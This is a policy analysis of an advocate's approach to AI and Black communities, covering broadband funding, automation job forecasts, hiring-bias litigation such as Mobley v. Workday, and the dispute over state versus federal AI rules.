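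The lawsuit concerned only one of the act's three programmes, as the American Library Association's *Federal court permits suit on Trump-halted Digital Equity Act to proceed* (2026) points out, so the ruling doesn't by itself restore the $1.44 billion for states. Trump has also asked Congress to eliminate the funding in the 2027 budget, according to Route Fifty's *Advocates pledge action to restore digital equity grants* (2026). A new round of applications doesn't guarantee that Wilson's institute will get its old award back.

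The new round will also test Wilson's claim about race. *Statement on Federal Court Decision to Reinstate Digital Equity Act Grant Funding*, by Community Networks, calls the loss of the race provision real but predicts little change in whom the programme serves, because it still covers people on low incomes. Marc Morial, president of the National Urban League, disagrees. In a statement published by Tomlin-Crutchfield (2026) in *Court Ruling on Digital Equity Act Continues Judicial Assault on Racial Justice*, he said such rulings acknowledge racial inequality while taking away the government's tools to address it. Tribble (2026) reported in September, in *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*, that the decision had already halted digital-skills programmes for racial minorities. Some of the groups running those programmes could presumably reapply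 to serve poor or rural residents. If they do and the racial gap still doesn't shrink, Wilson will have much better evidence for her claim than the 2016 study.

Congress has also considered tying broadband money to a pause on state AI laws. The Joint Center, a think tank that studies policy for Black Americans, objected that poorer Southern states with large Black populations would feel the most pressure to accept the pause, and so would have to choose between internet access and protection from biased AI.

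### The jobs argument

In the MIT Solve application, Wilson compares what automation could do to Black families with what happened to her own family in Houston, where she grew up. Her father lost his job at a car plant in the 1980s as the work moved overseas, and the family fell below the poverty line.

She relies mainly on McKinsey, a consulting firm, for evidence. In 2023 she cited its estimate that Black workers are more likely to lose their jobs to automation because so many work in support roles. The Plug's article on Wilson cites a 2021 McKinsey estimate that 42% of the Black labour force held jobs that automation could affect by 2030. Automation may change a job without eliminating it, so the estimate isn't a forecast that 42% will be out of work. In its application, the institute makes a much stronger claim, that 70% of Black people's low-skill jobs "will be automated".

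McKinsey's newer projections support Wilson's concern, but the differences between racial groups are modest. Gioino (2026), in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, reported McKinsey's November 2026 estimates for the period to 2035. AI and automation could take over about the same share of work in every racial group. Of the hours taken over, 40% would disappear as human work for Black workers, compared with 37% for white workers. In the rest of those hours, the technology would help a person do the job.

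McKinsey attributes this to the kinds of work people do. Employers can most easily automate routine tasks that are easy to check and do little harm if done wrong, such as answering a simple billing question, and Black workers spend more of their time on these tasks. They also do more physical work, which robots are starting to do.

McKinsey found that Black workers are about 20% more likely than white workers to need an entirely new occupation. Switching can be hard, especially for people on low pay. Among workers who earn less than $38,000 a year and may have to move, only about 10% have a direct route into a growing job without a pay cut or much retraining. McKinsey still expects Black workers' total hours to grow by 2.1% over the decade, compared with 3.4% for white workers. That is slower growth, not the "decimation of jobs" that Wilson said Black people were asking her about in 2022.

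Goldman Sachs economists say a wave of AI layoffs has yet to appear, but they expect larger effects after 2027, according to Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

Joint Center's *Opportunities and Challenges of AI for Black Workers in the Rural South* (9 November 2026) examines jobs and internet access together. It finds Black workers overrepresented in 17 of the 30 occupations most vulnerable to automation, but the overall difference is small. Black people hold 13.7% of these jobs and make up 12.3% of the population. The report also draws on interviews with professionals in education, technology and workforce training, mainly in Alabama. They described people in Black rural communities as curious about AI but worried about its effects on the environment and about losing land that their families had held for generations, as data centres spread across the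 South. The workers' views are therefore second-hand.

The Joint Center recommends community benefit agreements, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Report Examines the Future of Artificial Intelligence for the Black Rural Workforce* (2026). These are binding contracts between a community and a company. For example, a data-centre developer might promise to train and hire residents and limit its water use in return for local support. Such agreements fit Wilson's view of expertise, since residents don't need to understand computer chips to know what they want from the developer.

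### Gains for Black workers and businesses

Many Black Americans already use AI, by some measures more than other Americans do. Jobs for the Future, an employment nonprofit, surveyed 2,754 people, 529 of them Black. Dorsey, James and colleagues (2025) report in *AI in the Black Community* that 53% of the Black respondents used AI daily or weekly, compared with 39% of the whole sample. They also interviewed 29 Black Americans. One, who runs a creative agency in Cleveland, had taken on a $10,000 project that he said would have been impossible without AI. Another, a mother of eight, used ChatGPT to improve her CV and cover letters.

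Businesses show a similar pattern. The technology news outlet Technical.ly cites Intuit QuickBooks research in which 79% of Black-owned businesses used AI tools, compared with 62% of other businesses.

These figures complicate Wilson's account of Black communities being left behind. The obstacle for the business owners is more often money than access. Danielle Canty's *AI is expanding opportunity* describes a wellness entrepreneur in Dayton, Ohio, who uses AI for work that once required a team she couldn't afford. But most Black-owned businesses have no employees, and Canty argues that without capital, their owners can't use the time AI saves to grow. Technical.ly says Black founders received 0.4% of startup funding in 2024, although its dollar amounts, $730 million out of $314 billion, come to about 0.2%.

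Black Americans could gain from AI and still fall further behind. In a widely repeated estimate, McKinsey warns that AI could widen the racial wealth gap by $43 billion a year, which Canty dates to 2045. American households might gain almost $500 billion a year, and Black Americans are about 14% of the population, so a proportional share would be about $70 billion. McKinsey assumes that they would continue to get 38 cents of each dollar of that share, or about $27 billion, which leaves them $43 billion short. Broadband alone wouldn't raise that 38-cent figure much.

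High AI use among workers and business owners is also weak evidence about people like the 70-year-old woman with no computer whom Wilson often mentions. Black Americans who are online may be keen users of AI while others are shut out.

### AI's future threats and today's needs

In 2024 Wilson complained that foundations were creating funds for AI's threats and opportunities but offering little immediate help with states' and cities' digital-equity plans. The practical help she found missing included support in meeting the conditions of federal grants. Some grants reimburse an organisation only after it has spent the money. Others require matching funds or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the organisation fails to deliver. A large internet company can arrange this easily, but a small church nonprofit often can't. A fairly small private grant could therefore help a nonprofit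 obtain a much larger public one, which is probably Wilson's best argument to funders.

Wilson doesn't say how much foundations gave to AI or to broadband, though, so she hasn't shown that AI took money from broadband. The largest setback since then came when the Trump administration cancelled her institute's $12 million award, which donors would not have prevented by ending their funding for AI research.

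Wilson offers less support for her charge of fear-mongering about existential risk, the chance that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Her essay gives no reason to think this chance is small. Executives may exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, but it could still be real.

Mollenkamp and Amistoso (2026) share her impatience. In *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*, they contrast leaders' debates about a future threat with the environmental harm that data centres already cause in many Black and brown communities.

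But governments and foundations can pay for both kinds of work, and the two often need different people, such as biologists who study whether AI could help someone make a virus and volunteers who teach older people to use email. The same communities have a stake in both. According to the institute's MIT Solve application, Black people were more likely to die of Covid-19, and a third of them had no internet for remote work or school. If someone used advanced AI to start a worse pandemic, these communities would probably again be among the hardest hit. By Wilson's reasoning, this gives them a strong claim to help decide how much risk AI companies may take.

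## How Wilson's approach compares with other civil-rights approaches to AI

Civil-rights groups broadly agree with Wilson that AI can harm Black Americans, but they pursue different remedies. Some want laws that people can enforce in court. Others advise lawmakers or teach people to use AI. A few critics doubt that including Black people in AI is a remedy.

### Laws that people can enforce

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which fights racial discrimination through the courts, wants states to remain free to act against companies whose AI discriminates. Color Of Change, a large online racial-justice organisation, calls for regular audits, community review boards and strong data-protection laws in its 2024 agenda, *Advancing Equity and Reimagining Technology*. It says it aims only to make AI follow principles of fairness, not to create new technology.

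A bias test, such as one with matched CVs, produces a numerical result. Auditors repeat such tests on a schedule and record the results. A rejected applicant who has the right to sue can take those results to court, where lawyers can also demand documents the company wants to keep private.

American employment law already gives applicants part of this. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, they don't have to prove that an employer meant to discriminate. It can be enough that a hiring method rejects one racial group much more often and the employer can't show that the job requires the method. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a group's pass rate counts as evidence against the employer if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If software passes 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the Black rate is only 75% of the white rate. In April 2025 President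 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

One such lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in federal court in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley studied at Morehouse College, an HBCU in Atlanta, so his CV could reveal his race even without a question about it on the application.

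Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring role to Workday. She dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but kept the claim that its software had a discriminatory effect. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the case, but only on the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. For now, the case matters mainly because it could let people sue the software's maker as well as the employer that uses it.

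Wilson's institute also supports bias testing. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a 2025 collection from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), includes the institute's HEART Engine, a platform meant to train people as public interest technologists and match them with jobs. The institute lists bias auditing of hiring AI among the platform's critical requirements and cites Color Of Change's 2022 agenda. But if the institute audits only its own platform, the audits won't give applicants rejected elsewhere anything they can use in court.

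### Advice to lawmakers

*Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans* is a February 2024 guide for the Congressional Black Caucus by Toft Djanegara, Zhang and colleagues from Stanford University and Black in AI, an organisation that works to broaden representation in the field. It covers generative AI, healthcare and education, but omits policing because other researchers had already documented it. It leaves the choice of regulations to lawmakers.

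The guide supports Wilson's case for including people who aren't engineers. It says that hiring more diverse computer scientists won't solve the problem, even though the group behind the guide exists partly to diversify the field. Bias can enter when someone chooses which problem to solve. For example, a school district that orders software to predict which pupils will misbehave has made a questionable choice before any programmer starts work. The guide also says that AI models tend to sort people into fixed racial categories, often the five that the Census Bureau uses, which may fit a mixed-race person badly.

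The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies (2025) gave more specific advice in its March comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It asked federal agencies to assess which workers an AI system might displace before introducing it. It also asked for a national retraining programme with apprenticeships, more money for AI education, and grants and loans for entrepreneurs. The Joint Center presented job losses as a threat to national competitiveness, probably because the administration cared about beating other countries.

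These requests are close to Wilson's own priorities. The Joint Center also said it wanted "AI accountability", but none of its four recommendations includes a bias audit or a right to sue. Officials could accept all four and still leave someone like Mobley with no new legal protection.

### Training people to use AI

*If AI Is the New Language of Power* (Sharpton, 2026) presented an AI literacy programme from the National Action Network, the civil-rights organisation that the Rev. Al Sharpton founded. The programme aims to give marginalised communities more economic power. Days later, in *We must be AI fluent — or be left behind* (2026), Sharpton wrote that when a new technology arrives, these communities have to adapt to systems they did not design.

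Wilson also wants people to help design the systems. The HEART Engine would teach AI skills and prepare graduates to help communities decide how to use AI. According to ITU, its pilot sites are Spelman College and Ebenezer Baptist Church in Atlanta. The institute hopes to add simulations for training policymakers.

Training is politically easy to support. The current US administration opposes many state AI laws, but its Department of Labor launched a free AI course that Americans can take entirely by text message. Companies also support training, and they can teach thousands of people to write better prompts without giving them a say over their products. National Action Network (2025), for example, described its part in Google's first "AI University", a day of practical lessons for nonprofits and small businesses.

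The network doesn't treat training as a substitute for law, though. Sharpton signed the Lawyers' Committee's statement on state AI laws and called for "enforceable, adaptive safeguards". County commissioner Rodney Ellis also combines training with accountability for developers in *Closing the Next Digital Divide*, a November 2026 BlackPressUSA op-ed about an AI training initiative in Houston.

### Rejecting inclusion as the remedy

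Senator Cory Booker once said it was important to have African Americans "at the table" for AI. Visible Magazine's *What Senator Cory Booker gets wrong about Black people and AI* replies that Black people are already at the centre of AI, because police, prisons and schools use it on them. The unsigned essay describes prisons that turn visitors away because of unreliable face recognition, and a school where the writer worked and pupils learned through a technology company's platform. The school had a 99% graduation rate and a 38% literacy rate.

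The writer warns that adding Black people to training data won't fix this. If a police system already labels Black people as criminals, better data about them could help it watch them more closely. The same objection applies to Wilson's "Black joy" datasets, although a recording of a grandmother's recipes is less risky than a collection of faces.

The essay argues only partly for refusal. It also calls for a federal body to test and approve AI systems, as regulators do with new medicines, and many people would have to take part in that process. The essay rejects the idea that visibility protects Black people, and objects to politicians who discuss AI's harms only with company executives.

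Wilson also rejects some uses of AI, such as police robot dogs. She told The Plug that she wanted Black people to be able to "make choices in the automated world" based on their own values. Those choices could reasonably include avoiding a system entirely.

### Whether investment or regulation should come first

In 2024 Wilson emphasized investment, though she didn't say that regulation should wait. Color Of Change emphasizes rules more, but its agenda also asks Congress to fully fund the Digital Equity Act and renew the home-internet subsidy. Color Of Change also provides a racial comparison missing from Wilson's figures: 38% of Black people in the rural South have no internet at home, compared with 23% of white residents.

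Lawsuits are slow, which strengthens the case for investment. Two years after Mobley sued, the court was still deciding who could join him. A cashier who loses a job to self-checkout needs money and retraining long before a court would rule. The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies cites a study in which 44% of Black households, compared with 16% of white ones, couldn't support themselves for three months without income.

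But Mobley already had a degree and could apply online. If his account is right, more training wouldn't have helped him, because the software would have rejected him anyway. Investment is also easy to reverse, as when Wilson's institute lost its federal grant. Rights that Congress writes into law usually last longer, although they do little for people who can't afford a lawyer when the government stops bringing cases.

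Researchers could test how much training and regulation depend on each other by randomly offering training to half of a group of jobseekers. They could then compare how trained and untrained applicants fare with employers whose hiring software has passed an independent audit and with employers whose software has not been checked. If training helps Black applicants only with the audited employers, regulation should come first. If it helps about equally with both, Wilson's emphasis on skills would have much stronger support. Until there is such a study, a funder has good reason to pay for both training and regulation.

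### Whether a seat at the table changes outcomes

Brookings' *Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech* (2024) argues for inclusion much as Wilson does. The lab brings together civil-rights experts, ethicists and others because who is involved "really matters in the beginning", before a company has settled a system's design. It also connects AI to internet access.

Brookings points to Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman whom Detroit police arrested in February 2023 after face-recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect in a robbery and carjacking. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect. Someone with experience of wrongful arrests might have told the police not to rely on a match alone. But a lawsuit forced Detroit to adopt strict limits on arrests based on face recognition. The city agreed to them in 2024 to settle with Robert Williams, a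 Black man whom its police had also arrested after a false match.

Color Of Change reports influencing companies through both direct talks and public pressure. It says it persuaded the AI companies Anthropic and ElevenLabs to expand their election policies to deal better with attempts to target Black voters. It also helped lead an advertising boycott of Facebook by more than 1,000 companies, after which Facebook released its final civil-rights audit and agreed to appoint a vice president for civil rights. These are the organisation's own accounts, and a new policy or executive doesn't prove that users benefited. Still, a company has more reason to listen to a group that can organise a boycott if talks fail.

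Wilson's view of company partnerships depends on a similar independence. In 2022 The Plug asked her whether HBCUs should work with companies such as Apple and Google that faced allegations of discrimination. She supported the companies' pledges to HBCUs and wanted them kept. But she advised reading the fine print, because companies still had a lot of work to do on their own workforces and might make a gift mainly to show investors their good intentions.

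Wilson's preferred model was Stillman College's arrangement with her own institute. The college used foundation money to support a Black-owned research organisation instead of building its programme around a large technology company. Wilson has an obvious interest in that model. It also relies on foundation money, and she told The Plug that donors were "episodic" and that the surge in giving after George Floyd's death probably wouldn't last.

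By 2025 the institute had corporate partners for the HEART Engine. ITU lists Microsoft, the Omidyar Network, the Kapor Center and a group called AI Newbies as "funders and infrastructure partners", but doesn't say which gave money and which gave technology. Omidyar also helped fund Color Of Change's agenda, so the two approaches share a donor. By Wilson's standard, a college that joins such a project should ask who owns the students' data, whether its teachers may criticise the sponsor and whether students will learn anything besides the sponsor's products. If the sponsor won't put the answers in the contract, the college should probably decline to join.

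Critics could check whether a seat lends approval to a company or agency by comparing what representatives asked for when they joined with what the company or agency later did. They should also check whether the representatives criticised the company or agency less after joining, and whether it used their names to defend decisions they had opposed. A seat may still be worth having when its holder loses most votes, if the minutes are public and the holder can publicly resign in protest. Even then, the seat can be abolished, as happened when the FCC ended its diversity council.

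### Whether states or Congress should set the rules

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, usually through a statute passed by Congress. Supporters of AI preemption failed twice in 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Congress later declined to include a similar measure in the annual defence bill.

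President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. According to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, he wanted one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of 50 state ones. The order directs federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws, and states with such laws could face restrictions on broadband money. The White House said it would spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to Fortune (2026).

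A single national standard might spare a firm that sells hiring software in every state from running several versions of the same bias test and keeping separate records for each. But it helps applicants only if it contains real protections. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that Trump's AI agenda puts innovation ahead of the inclusion and safety of Black Americans.

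Eight civil-rights organisations opposed the order in a joint statement on the Lawyers' Committee's website. (They call it Order 14179, the number of an earlier order on AI.) They argue that only an act of Congress can preempt state law, and they treat the order's instruction to White House advisers to draft a bill as a partial admission of this. They object that the order singles out state laws against algorithmic discrimination. They also cite a poll in which 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", although that wording encourages agreement.

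The same groups want Congress to act. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called for strong federal protections, and Derrick Johnson of the NAACP said federal leadership should "raise the floor". A federal floor would let Illinois demand stricter tests than Congress does. The groups object to a federal ceiling, which would forbid stricter state tests, especially if the federal law provided almost no protections itself.

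In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework. The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) said a bipartisan draft, almost certainly this one, would largely stop states from regulating AI developers and could block antidiscrimination requirements. Fortune reported on 14 June that leading members of both parties had attacked the House proposal. At that point the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

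Wilson takes no side on preemption in her main essays and interviews on AI, which predate the order. Her view cannot safely be inferred from the civil-rights groups' positions or from her work with states on broadband. The order does create a conflict between two things she cares about, broadband money and protection from biased AI.

Setting federal minimum rules and letting states adopt stricter ones fits the history of civil-rights enforcement better than leaving everything to either level of government. Sharpton says states have historically driven that enforcement, for example through fair-employment laws. But state and city laws also required the segregated bus seating that Montgomery's boycotters fought, and a federal court struck those laws down.

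Courts can decide how much of the order is legal, but they can't determine whether state AI laws work. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. Auditors could test that law by sending matched CVs to employers in Illinois and neighboring Indiana and comparing the racial gaps in responses. However, many employers use the same software in both states, so a software company that fixed its product for Illinois might also fix it for Indiana. The comparison would then understate the law's effect, and auditors would need results from before 2026 to see the improvement.
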